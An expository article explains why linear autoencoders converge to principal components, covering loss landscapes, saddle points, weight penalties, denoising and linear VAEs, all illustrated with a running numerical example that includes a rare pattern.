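# Why autoencoders learn principal components before finer structure

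## Autoencoders, variance and principal components

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. To keep it from simply copying, the designer makes it convert the input into a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and rebuild the input from that code alone. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data and prepare inputs for other models, and researchers use them to look for the hidden factors behind a set of measurements.

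The simplest autoencoder, the linear autoencoder, multiplies the input by one matrix to get the code and multiplies the code by another to reconstruct the input. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed independently in the 1930s, describes data by the directions in which they vary most. An optimally trained linear autoencoder keeps those same directions, and training usually finds them in order of variance, largest first. The autoencoder learns finer structure later or not at all, and it is often hard to tell which.

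### The network and its loss

The encoder takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a code z, a list of k numbers, where k is called the code width. The decoder takes z and returns a reconstruction x̂, which again has d numbers. The MIT course notes chapter *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)* illustrates this with images of handwritten digits and a code width of 2. Each image becomes a point on a flat plot, and images of the same digit land close together, although the training data had no labels.

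If k equals d, the encoder and decoder can both pass their input through unchanged, which makes the reconstruction perfect but useless. Making k smaller than d creates a bottleneck. The lecturers at MIT caution that nothing guarantees a narrow code for the digits will hold each digit's identity, rotation and stroke thickness. The code that training finds depends on how the designer scores the errors.

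Autoencoders are usually scored by squared reconstruction loss. For one input, this is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences over all d entries, and the training loss is its average over the samples. Squaring gives a large error more weight, but averaging reduces its effect if it is infrequent. An error of 2 adds four times as much to a sample's loss as an error of 1. If it occurs in one sample out of a hundred, it adds 0.04 to the average loss, the same as an error of 0.2 in every sample.

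Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with the network's weights as the position on the map. MIT's *Gradient Descent* describes the method as a walk downhill that repeatedly finds the direction of steepest descent and takes a small step that way. The length of each step is the slope times a constant, the learning rate. Suppose the landscape has one weight w and height (w − 2)², and the walk starts at w = 4. A learning rate of 0.5 reaches the bottom in one step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each time, from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28, and is still about 0.21 after ten steps. More steps would reduce it further, but the most common practice is to stop after a preset number. In less regular landscapes, the walk can also stall on a level patch that is not the bottom.

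### Variance and its directions

The variance of a measurement is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two measurements is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For any vector v of length one, the variance of the data along v is vᵀΣv. This is the variance of the points' positions after each is projected perpendicularly onto a line in the direction of v.

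Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction, but an eigenvector only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that Σv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, describes eigenvectors as directions of "pure scaling". Suppose two exam scores each have variance 5, with covariance 3. Multiplying (1, 0) by this covariance matrix gives (5, 3), which points in a different direction. Multiplying (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so the direction in which both scores rise together is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Multiplying (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the direction in which one score rises and the other falls is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. On a scatter plot, the students form a slanted ellipse with (1, 1) along its long axis and (1, −1) along its short one.

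Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, and one can always choose eigenvectors that are at right angles to one another. Chen gives a short argument that no direction has more variance than the top eigenvector. Any vector v of length one is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and the squares of their lengths add up to one. The variance along v is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by those squares, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The same argument shows that the second eigenvector has the most variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

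These eigenvectors are the principal components. Components with large eigenvalues are the leading ones, and those with small eigenvalues are the minor ones. (Statisticians often keep the name for the coordinates of the data along these directions. Machine-learning papers mostly use it for the directions themselves.)

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) analyses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from the early mammal *Kuehneotherium*. All nine measurements increase together along the first component, so it represents overall size, and it accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The second component contrasts length with height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape, and it accounts for 16.7%. Two numbers per tooth can therefore replace nine and keep more than 95% of the variance.

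Percentages like these make sense because PCA divides the variance up differently without changing the total. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, which always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For the exam scores, the diagonal entries give 5 + 5 = 10 and the eigenvalues give 8 + 2 = 10.

PCA is a kind of autoencoder. Its code is the coordinates along the k leading components, and its decoder multiplies each component by its coordinate and adds up the results. Because the components are at right angles, the squared error for a sample is, by Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of the squares of the dropped coordinates. The average loss is therefore the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. Plaut (2018) notes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that no other linear map through a code of the same width has a smaller squared error.

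A raw loss means little without a scale, so researchers often divide it by the total variance. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²), where x̄ is the mean of the data.

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is what a network would get by always returning the mean. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that FVU is an average of the unexplained fraction in each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the total variance. Missing a direction with a tiny share entirely barely affects the score. They found an extreme case with sparse autoencoders, which have a wide code but allow only a few active entries for any one input. On the internal activations of a language model, these networks explained 99.96% of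 the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

### A running example

Suppose a dataset has four centred, independent coordinates, x₁ to x₄, with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.0396. Because the coordinates are independent, every covariance between them is zero, so the four axes are already the principal components. x₁, x₂ and x₃ can be ordinary measurements, present in every sample, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1.

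The coordinate x₄ is a rare pattern, like a scratch on one machine part in a hundred. It is 0 in 99% of the samples and 2 in the other 1%, so its mean before centring is 0.02 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2² = 0.0396. When the pattern is present, it is as large as a typical deviation of x₂ and twice as large as one of x₃. Its variance is low only because it seldom occurs.

| Direction | Variance | Share of total | Explained with all directions down to this one |
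|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| x₂ | 4 | 28.5% | 92.6% |
| x₃ | 1 | 7.1% | 99.7% |
| x₄ (rare pattern) | 0.0396 | 0.3% | 100% |
| Total | 14.0396 | 100% | |

An autoencoder that keeps x₁, x₂ and x₃ exactly and drops x₄ has a loss of 0.0396 and an FVU of 0.0396 / 14.0396, or about 0.28%, so it explains 99.7% of the variance. This is well above 70%, which Jolliffe and Cadima mention as a common, if subjective, threshold for deciding how many components to keep. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ would also exceed that threshold.

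Yet the network reconstructs none of the rare pattern. It returns the mean of x₄ for every sample, whether or not the scratch is present. The squared error is 0.02², or 0.0004, when the scratch is absent and 1.98², or about 3.92, when it is present. One per cent of the samples therefore account for 99% of the remaining loss, which the average does not show. The unexplained fraction is 0 for x₁, x₂ and x₃ and 1 for x₄, but x₄ has a weight of only 0.0028 in the average.

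### Four questions that people run together

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) asked why autoencoders with convincing reconstructions can be poor at recognising images. They argued that reconstruction uses a network's capacity mostly on the high-variance part of the data, and that the network learns this part first. They also argued that the network eventually learns the low-variance part if training lasts long enough, and that this part is more useful for recognition. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

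At the lowest point of its loss landscape, a linear autoencoder with code width k keeps the principal subspace, which is the space spanned by the k leading components. This optimum doesn't depend on how the network is trained. In the running example, the optimal solution with a code width of 3 drops x₄. A code width of 4 is enough to keep everything, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

PCA can be computed directly from the covariance matrix without training, so it has no order of learning. Gradient descent does have one. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found that the networks they analysed learn the leading components one after another. However, a network that learns components in sequence may still learn all of them eventually.

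The loss at a single point in training does not show whether a network has yet to learn a missing pattern or has no room for it. Suppose one network with k = 3 has finished training, and another with k = 4 was stopped before it had begun to reproduce x₄. Both return the mean for the rare pattern and have an FVU of 0.28%, and their reconstructions can agree on every sample. Further training could recover the pattern in the wider network, but the narrower one could not make room for it without giving up something else.

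Variance is a reasonable rule of thumb for importance, and PCA is often taught on that basis, but it can mislead. Chen lists "variance as informativeness" among PCA's key principles, and Jolliffe and Cadima describe variability as statistical information. In Jolliffe and Cadima's fossil tooth data, size alone accounts for 78.8% of the variance, so a strict 70% rule would keep size and discard shape. But it is mainly the shape component that separates the teeth into two groups, one probably a species of *Kuehneotherium* and the other an unidentified related animal.

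Variance also depends on the units of measurement, as Jolliffe and Cadima stress. If x₄ is a length in centimetres, recording it in millimetres raises its variance a hundredfold, to 3.96. That is more than the variance of x₃ and nearly as much as that of x₂, even though the scratches have not changed.

Data can even have structure that does not appear in the covariance matrix. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, built artificial data from two hidden factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. Only one of them affects the covariance. A linear autoencoder missed the other factor. A suitable nonlinear autoencoder recovered both, although its reconstruction loss on new data was higher than the linear one's.

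## What a linear autoencoder converges to

A 1936 theorem about matrices implies that the best linear autoencoder keeps the principal subspace. A 1989 result shows that the loss has no other local minimum where gradient descent could settle.

### From two matrices to one projection

The encoder is a k × d matrix B and the decoder is a d × k matrix A, so z = Bx and x̂ = ABx. We assume for now that the data have mean zero. Training changes A and B together, and the loss is not convex in the two jointly. But Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, pointed out that it is convex in either matrix while the other stays fixed, so ordinary least squares can then find the minimum.

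Fix the encoder first. This determines the k code values of every sample, and the decoder has to predict each of the d inputs from them. That amounts to d linear regressions, with the joint solution

A = ΣBᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹.

In the running example with k = 1, one possible encoder adds the first two coordinates, giving z = x₁ + x₂. The code has variance 9 + 4 = 13, and its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are 9 and 4. The best decoder therefore returns 9z/13 for x₁ and 4z/13 for x₂. It returns 0 for x₃ and x₄ because they are independent of the code. The loss is about 6.58.

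With that decoder fixed, every reconstruction is a combination of the decoder's columns, so it lies in the space they span. The point in that space nearest to x is the perpendicular projection of x onto it. The best encoder therefore makes AB a perpendicular projection, which gives B = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, the pseudoinverse of A. In the example, the decoder's output always lies along (9, 4, 0, 0), and projecting onto that line lowers the loss from 6.58 to 5.86. The same step improves any autoencoder that is not already a projection, so we only need to search among projections for the best one.

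Baldi and Hornik suggested training the network by alternating these two steps. In the example, a second round brings the loss to 5.23, and further rounds bring it towards 5.0396. But an encoder that starts by reading only x₂ never changes. Its best decoder reproduces only x₂, and the best encoder for that decoder again reads only x₂, so the loss stays at 10.0396.

### Choosing the projection

Let P be the projection onto some k-dimensional subspace. Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖x − Px‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖Px‖². The loss averages this error over the samples, so it equals the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. The best subspace is therefore the one that captures the most variance.

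For k = 1 this is the top eigenvector, by the weighted-average argument above. A similar argument works for any k. Choose unit vectors q₁, …, q_k at right angles to one another that span the subspace, and call the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. The variance along each q is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squares of its components along the eigenvectors. Adding up over all the q's gives

variance kept = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ_d s_d, where sᵢ = (q₁·vᵢ)² + … + (q_k·vᵢ)².

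Each sᵢ is the squared length of vᵢ after projection onto the subspace, so it cannot exceed 1. All the sᵢ together add up to k, because each q has length one and contributes 1 to the total. The subspace thus has k units of weight to spread over the eigenvalues, with at most one unit on each. The largest possible total puts a full unit on each of the k largest eigenvalues, which leaves

lowest loss = λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d.

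If λ_k is strictly larger than λ_{k+1}, only the principal subspace achieves the lowest loss. In the running example, that loss is 5.0396 for k = 1, 1.0396 for k = 2 and 0.0396 for k = 3.

Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved a stronger result while working on a problem in psychology. Factor theory held that a table of much lower rank, built from a few independent patterns, would closely approximate a table of N people's scores on n tests. Eckart and Young rotated the rows and columns of the score table until it became diagonal, with non-negative entries now called singular values. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values and replaces the others with zeros. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the values it removes. For N centred samples, each squared singular value is N times an eigenvalue of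 Σ, so the average error per sample is again the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

The theorem is stronger because it covers every table of rank r, however it was produced. A linear decoder with k code values can only produce a table of rank k or less, no matter how complicated the encoder is. In *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) therefore called nonlinear hidden units "useless" for reconstruction and proposed computing the best weights directly from the singular value decomposition instead of training. The nonlinear autoencoder of Conde Mendes and colleagues found a hidden factor but had a higher loss. It had a linear decoder and a code width of 1, so it could not have beaten the best linear network on reconstruction.

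### One minimum and many saddles

Training might still stop somewhere other than the optimum, because gradient descent stops at any critical point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Baldi and Hornik found all of these points, assuming that Σ is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues.

At a critical point where the decoder's k columns are independent, each matrix is the least-squares solution for the other. The encoder's solution makes the whole map a projection P. The decoder's solution is a regression, so its errors are uncorrelated with the code. The part of the data that the network drops is then uncorrelated with the part it keeps, which means ΣP = PΣ. Applying both sides to an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ gives Σ(Pv) = λ(Pv), so Pv is either zero or an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Because the eigenvalues are distinct, Pv must be a multiple of v, and for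 a projection that multiple can only be 0 or 1. The network therefore either keeps or drops each principal component entirely.

Any choice of k components gives a critical point, and its loss is the total variance minus the eigenvalues of the components it keeps. There are also critical points that keep fewer than k components and leave part of the code idle. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) labels critical points with strings of zeros and ones, where a 1 marks a component that the network keeps. With k = 1, the running example has five:

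| Component kept | Label | Loss | Components that offer a way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1000 | 5.0396 | none (the minimum) |
| x₂ | 0100 | 10.0396 | x₁ |
| x₃ | 0010 | 13.0396 | x₁, x₂ |
| x₄ | 0001 | 14 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| none (the zero map) | 0000 | 14.0396 | all four |

If the network keeps x₂ and its direction tilts slightly towards x₁, from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 1, 0, 0), the variance along it rises from 4 to 4.0495 and the loss falls from 10.0396 to 9.9901. An equal tilt towards x₃ raises the loss to 10.0693. Because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, the original point is a saddle point. Baldi and Hornik used the same tilt in their proof. Whenever the network keeps a component with eigenvalue λⱼ and drops one with a larger eigenvalue λᵢ, a tilt of size ε lowers the loss by ε²(λᵢ − λⱼ)/(1 + ε²). This reduction is positive for any nonzero ε, however small, so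 only the leading set of components can be a minimum.

Baldi (1988), in *Linear Learning*, added that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape because the loss decreases in fewer directions from them (see the table). He also argued that linear networks with more layers, where the narrowest layer acts as the code, have no local minima apart from the global one. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any depth and any widths. With more than one hidden layer, though, there are some saddles where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction.

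Baldi and Hornik acknowledged that gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a saddle. Citing earlier simulations, they thought this unlikely in practice, especially when each update uses only one or a few samples. With a single hidden layer, every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and gradient descent from random starting weights almost never converges to one. It can still take a long time to pass close to a saddle.

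The map AB converges, but the individual weights may keep changing. For instance, doubling the decoder's weights and halving the encoder's leaves the map unchanged. In *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) trained networks on small random batches and found that the decoder's weights kept growing slowly after the map had reached the PCA solution. The growth stopped near the point where larger decoder weights would have made training unstable.

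### What the result depends on

A loss other than squared error can have a different optimum. Suppose one coordinate is always 1 or −1, and another is 0 in 97% of the samples and 5 or −5 in the rest. Their variances are 1 and 0.75, so under squared error a network that can keep only one of them should keep the first. If the loss were the fourth power of the error, dropping the first would give an average loss of 1 and dropping the second would give 0.03 × 625 = 18.75, so the network should keep the second.

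*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) showed that, with a bottleneck, smooth convex losses other than squared error can have many bad local minima. The maps that fit through a narrow code do not form a convex set. For example, a map that keeps only x₁ and a map that keeps only x₂ each need a code width of 1, but their average needs a width of 2. Squared error still avoids bad local minima because of special geometric properties of these maps. Without a bottleneck, no smooth convex loss has bad local minima.

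Bourlard and Kamp's result allows a nonlinear encoder, but a nonlinear decoder can do better than PCA. Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The variance is 0.5 in every direction, so the best linear autoencoder with k = 1 has a loss of 0.5. A nonlinear autoencoder can encode each point as its angle θ and decode it as (cos θ, sin θ), which reconstructs every point exactly.

Designers sometimes tie the weights, making the encoder the transpose of the decoder. This does not raise the lowest possible loss, because a perpendicular projection is symmetric, but it can create false minima. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, analysed tied networks whose codes are much narrower than their inputs. They considered data with no variance in many directions, as happens when there are fewer samples than dimensions.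 If the starting weights are large enough, the weights end up in these empty directions and stay there. When the weight vectors start with a squared length of 10, this happens if more than 60% of the directions are empty.

To see how the trap works, suppose a single code unit has a weight vector of length c that points along an empty direction. Adding a small component δ in a direction with variance 1 lets the network reproduce a little of that variance, which lowers the loss by about 2δ². But the decoder now also copies the signal into the empty direction, multiplied by c, which adds c²δ² to the loss. If c² is more than 2, any small change of this kind raises the loss. With separate weights, the decoder can move further towards the new direction than the encoder does, and the loss then falls. Golikov and colleagues note that their finding does not contradict Kawaguchi's theorem, which does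 not cover tied weights.

A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted version. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give the best linear solution and note that it differs from PCA. If independent noise of variance 1 were added to every coordinate in the running example, the best estimate of x₁ would be 0.9 times its noisy value, whereas a projection would return the noisy value unchanged.

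If k is at least d, there is no bottleneck, so the network can copy its input and reach zero reconstruction error. When Σ is invertible, the identity is the only linear map that achieves this, and it reproduces the smallest component as accurately as the largest. A linear autoencoder this wide that misses x₄ has therefore not minimized the reconstruction error. Its training may have stopped too early, or its loss may include an additional penalty.

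**Centred data.** Suppose every value of x₃ in the running example were larger by 10. Its average square would be 1 + 100 = 101, so a network with k = 1 and no bias terms (constants added to the code and the output) would keep x₃ and drop x₁, for a loss of 13.0396. Its code would mostly store the mean of x₃. A bias on the output fixes this because, as Plaut explains, its best value cancels the effect of the mean. The network then keeps x₁, and its loss returns to 5.0396. Subtracting the mean from the data before training has the same effect.

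The optimal subspace is unique only if λ_k is larger than λ_{k+1}. If x₂ and x₃ both had variance 4, a network with k = 2 could keep x₁ and any one direction in the plane of x₂ and x₃ with the same loss. Ties elsewhere in the list of eigenvalues do not affect uniqueness. If the gap is very small, the subspace is still unique, but a slightly different sample of data could reverse the order of the two eigenvalues' directions and change the subspace.

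**The choice of units.** The theorem holds in any units, but the solution depends on them. With x₄ in millimetres, a network with k = 3 keeps x₄ and drops x₃. When variables are correlated, changing the units also changes the directions of the components. For example, the two exam scores have variance 5 and covariance 3. Multiplying the marks on the first exam by ten gives a covariance matrix with 500 and 5 on its diagonal and 30 elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is close to (1, 0.06). Converted back to the old marks, this is (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 1). Eckart and Young gave every entry of their table equal weight, so a variable has more influence when its units make its numbers larger.

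The optimum depends on the data distribution only through its covariance matrix. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove the result for k = 1 and any distribution, including a finite sample. Replacing the rare scratch with faint noise of standard deviation 0.199 in every sample would therefore not change the optimum.

### What the theorem leaves open

Baldi and Hornik's result identifies the critical points but not the path that training takes between them. With k = 1, a network that starts near the zero map, at a loss of about 14.04, could descend directly to 5.04, or it could pass close to the saddle at 10.04 and spend most of its training there. With k = 3, the theorem guarantees that the optimum contains x₁, x₂ and x₃, but it would still hold if the network learned x₃ first or all three at the same rate. The theorem also gives no training time, so we cannot use it to determine whether a network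 that stops after a thousand steps has reached the optimum or has barely left its starting point.

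## The subspace, the individual components, and the effect of penalties

The optimum determines the map AB, but many pairs of matrices A and B produce the same map. A plain linear autoencoder therefore finds the principal subspace but not the individual components within it. Penalties on the weights can identify the components, but they also shrink each one and can remove the smallest.

### Many codes for one reconstruction

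In the running example with k = 2, one optimal code is (x₁, x₂). Another is (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and the decoder recovers x₁ as half the sum of the two entries and x₂ as half their difference. Both networks return the same reconstruction for every sample, with a loss of 1.0396, so neither code is preferable on the basis of the loss.

The same trick works with any invertible k × k matrix G. Replacing B with GB and A with AG⁻¹ changes the code from z to Gz, but the output stays the same because AG⁻¹GB = AB. Since G has k² entries, a network with a code width of 16 has 256 independent ways to change its weights without changing its output.

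Plaut notes that, unlike in PCA, the code's entries can be correlated and are in no particular order. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have variance 13, and their covariance is 5. The codes also may not be nested, meaning that a shorter code may not be the beginning of a longer one. Keeping only x₁ from the code (x₁, x₂) gives the best code of width 1, with a loss of 5.0396. Keeping only x₁ + x₂ from the other code gives a loss of 6.58, even with a newly fitted decoder.

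### Reading the components off the decoder

Plaut proposed recovering the principal components from the trained weights with a singular value decomposition, which factors the decoder as A = USVᵀ. The columns of U, called the left singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the diagonal entries of S measure how strongly the decoder stretches the code along each one. Plaut claimed that the left singular vectors are the principal components.

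Plaut tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digit images of 784 pixels each, with a code width of 16. The decoder's columns looked nothing like the components, but its left singular vectors closely matched all 16, apart from some reversed signs. A second test used 11,788 colour photographs of birds, with 196,608 numbers per image. That dataset was too large for a direct comparison with ordinary PCA, so Plaut instead checked that the coordinates along the recovered directions were nearly uncorrelated and had decreasing variances.

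Reconstruction error alone cannot explain these matches. Suppose the code in the running example is x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)/2. The decoder's columns are then (½, ½) and (1, −1) in the first two rows, and zero in the other rows. These columns are orthogonal and have different lengths, so the left singular vectors lie along the two diagonals rather than along x₁ and x₂. The loss is still 1.0396.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, found the explanation in Plaut's code, which penalized large weights. Plaut withdrew the theorem and calls the claim a hypothesis in the current version of the paper. Without a penalty, a safer method is to run PCA on the reconstructions. Whatever latent code the example network uses, its reconstructions have variance 9 along x₁, 4 along x₂ and none elsewhere.

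### Drift among equivalent solutions

Training itself can favour some of the equivalent solutions. Gradient descent on the full dataset with very small steps preserves the difference AᵀA − BBᵀ, so matrices that start balanced stay balanced. Training on small random batches upsets this balance, which is why Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth saw the decoder's weights keep growing after the map had reached the PCA solution.

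At that solution, the error on every sample is perpendicular to the decoder's columns, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero. The decoder still gets a nonzero gradient from each batch, because the kept and dropped parts of the data are uncorrelated over the whole dataset but slightly correlated by chance in any one batch. This gradient pushes the decoder's columns perpendicular to the subspace they span, and by Pythagoras' theorem this lengthens them.

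The growth rate for each component is proportional to its variance times the total dropped variance, at least for Gaussian data. In the running example with k = 2 and the code (x₁, x₂), the squared length of the first column would at first grow 2.25 times as fast as that of the second. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the columns all stop at about the same length, so their final lengths cannot be used to rank the components. If k is at least d, the network does not have to drop any variance, and this cause of drift disappears. In preliminary results, narrow autoencoders with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, show a similar drift.

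### What an L2 penalty keeps and deletes

An L2 penalty adds μ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), which is μ times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Engineers often use this penalty, called weight decay, to discourage large weights.

Its effect is easiest to see for a single mode, the part of the map that acts along one principal component. Suppose the component has variance λ, the encoder multiplies it by b and the decoder multiplies the result by a. The network then returns a fraction u = ab of the component. The reconstruction error is λ(1 − u)² and the penalty is μ(a² + b²). For a given u, the penalty is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2μu. The quantity to minimise is therefore

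λ(1 − u)² + 2μu.

Its derivative is −2λ(1 − u) + 2μ, which is zero at

u = 1 − μ/λ.

If λ is at most μ, the derivative is positive for every positive u, so the minimum is at u = 0 and the network deletes the component.

With μ = 0.05 and k = 4, the network in the running example returns 99.4% of x₁ and 95% of x₃. It returns none of the rare pattern, whose variance of 0.0396 is below the cut-off. The reconstruction loss is about 0.043 and the FVU is 0.31%, close to the 0.28% of an unpenalised network with k = 3. The penalised network has enough code dimensions to represent the pattern, but its optimum omits it, so more training would not recover it.

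The cut-off depends on how often scratches occur as well as on their size. If they appeared on 2% of the parts instead of 1%, the variance of x₄ would be 0.0784, and the network would reproduce them at 36% of their true size. With μ = 0.05, the network does not reproduce scratches of size 2 that appear on fewer than about 1.27% of the parts.

The effective strength of a penalty also depends on how the loss is scaled. Kunin and colleagues sum the squared error over the samples, so their penalty must be divided by the number of samples before it can be compared with a variance. Software that averages the error over the entries of each input effectively multiplies the penalty by the number of entries. For images with 784 pixels, a nominal penalty of 0.001 acts like μ = 0.784.

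The penalty discourages most choices of G because they make one matrix larger and the other smaller, or stretch some code directions and shrink others. Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point. The code can then only be rotated or reflected, which does not change the decoder's left singular vectors, so the principal components can be recovered from them.

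At the optimum, the decoder's singular values are the square roots of the fractions u. The singular values differ whenever the eigenvalues differ, so sorting them puts the components in order. In the example they are 0.997, 0.994 and 0.975. The eigenvalue corresponding to a singular value s is λ = μ/(1 − s²). However, the first two singular values are so close that small errors in the weights could mix x₁ with x₂.

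Kunin and colleagues compared three losses on 10,000 MNIST images with k = 9: one with no penalty, one with a penalty on the product, ‖AB‖², and one with a penalty on the encoder and decoder separately. The decoder's left singular vectors matched the components only with the separate penalty. They did not match under the other two losses because inserting G does not change the product. The separate penalty also creates no false minima, since the loss can still decrease from every critical point other than a global minimum.

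### Noise in the input and noise in the decoder

The penalty on the product is equivalent to training on noisy inputs. If the input is x + e, where e is independent noise of variance s², a mode that returns the fraction u makes an error of (1 − u)x − ue. The average square of this error is λ(1 − u)² + s²u², which is smallest at

u = λ/(λ + s²).

In *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018) derived this result and concluded that a suitable amount of noise helps a network ignore low-variance directions. They saw this as protection against overfitting, which makes sense if those directions contain little signal.

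Noise shrinks a direction but never removes it completely. With s² = 0.05, a network with k = 4 still returns 44% of the rare pattern. Pretorius and colleagues describe noise as a form of weight decay whose strength depends on the direction. The equivalent penalty is λs²/(λ + s²), or about 0.0497 for x₁ and 0.0221 for x₄. This penalty is always smaller than λ, so every direction stays above its cut-off.

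A sharp cut-off appears again in the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The model assumes that each data point is the decoder's output plus random noise of variance σ². Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises code distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) worked out the linear case in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. At the optimum, the decoder's column for a component has length √(λ − σ²), and the average reconstruction retains a fraction 1 − σ²/λ of the component. This fraction is the L2 formula with σ² in place of μ. If a direction's variance is below σ², the model treats all its variation as noise. A code entry with nothing left to encode then has the same distribution for every input, which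 researchers call posterior collapse.

Many public implementations fix σ² at 1. In the running example, that would delete x₃ as well as the rare pattern:

| Direction | Variance | Returned with L2 penalty, μ = 0.05 | Returned with input noise, s² = 0.05 | Returned by linear VAE, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| x₂ | 4 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 75% |
| x₃ | 1 | 95% | 95.2% | 0% |
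| x₄ (rare pattern) | 0.0396 | 0% | 44.2% | 0% |

If training also adjusts σ², its best value is the average eigenvalue of the components left out of the code. With k = 2, this average is 0.52, well below the variance of x₂. The noise then cannot eliminate any of the k leading components, and the collapsed solutions become saddles.

Most earlier papers attributed posterior collapse to the term that pulls the code distributions towards the standard normal. Lucas and colleagues showed that, for linear networks, maximising the exact likelihood of the data can lead to the same collapsed solutions. They also showed that, for these networks, the VAE's usual training objective adds no further local optima.

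They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 code entries on MNIST. They counted an entry as collapsed if its distribution was almost exactly standard normal for at least 99% of the images. With σ² fixed at 10, about 90% of the entries collapsed. The share fell to 27% at σ² = 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. The pattern was less regular for photographs of faces, where 2.5% of the entries collapsed at σ² = 1 but 33% at 0.1.

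The linear theory was less accurate when training adjusted σ². It predicts that the starting value of σ² should not matter, but on MNIST, runs that started at 10 ended with 74% of the code entries collapsed, and runs that started at 0.001 ended with 27%, although σ² finished between 1.2 and 1.33 in both cases. These percentages count collapsed entries and do not show which directions in the data the networks lost, if any, because a code with 200 entries may have more than it needs.

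### Learning the components in order

A linear VAE makes each column of its decoder a multiple of one principal component, but the columns can come in any order. Several other methods recover the individual components and also fix their order.

The oldest of them is Sanger's rule, which Terence Sanger published in 1989. Code unit i has a weight vector wᵢ and output yᵢ = wᵢ·x, and each sample changes its weights by

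Δwᵢ = η yᵢ(x − y₁w₁ − … − yᵢwᵢ),

where η is the learning rate. The first unit responds only to its own reconstruction error, so it converges to the top component. The second unit works on what the first leaves over. In the running example, once the first unit has learned x₁, the remainder has variances of 0, 4, 1 and 0.0396, so the second unit learns x₂. In an ordinary autoencoder, all the units share the same error, and nothing distinguishes the first from the second.

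*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) studies two ways to get the same order by changing the loss. One is nested dropout, an earlier method that cuts the code at a random place on each training step and sets every entry after the cut to zero. The entries that remain then have to be a good code by themselves, wherever the cut falls. If the example network with k = 2 uses one entry half the time and both entries the other half, the average loss is 3.04 for the code (x₁, x₂) and at least 3.81 for the code (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂).

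The other way is to give each code entry its own L2 penalty, with μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_k. At the best value of u, a component with variance λ on an entry with penalty μ contributes 2μ − μ²/λ to the loss. The total is lowest when the largest penalties are on the components with the smallest variances, which puts x₁ on the first entry, x₂ on the second and so on. Bao and colleagues proved that this ordered solution is the only minimum, apart from the signs of the components, if every penalty is smaller than λ_k.

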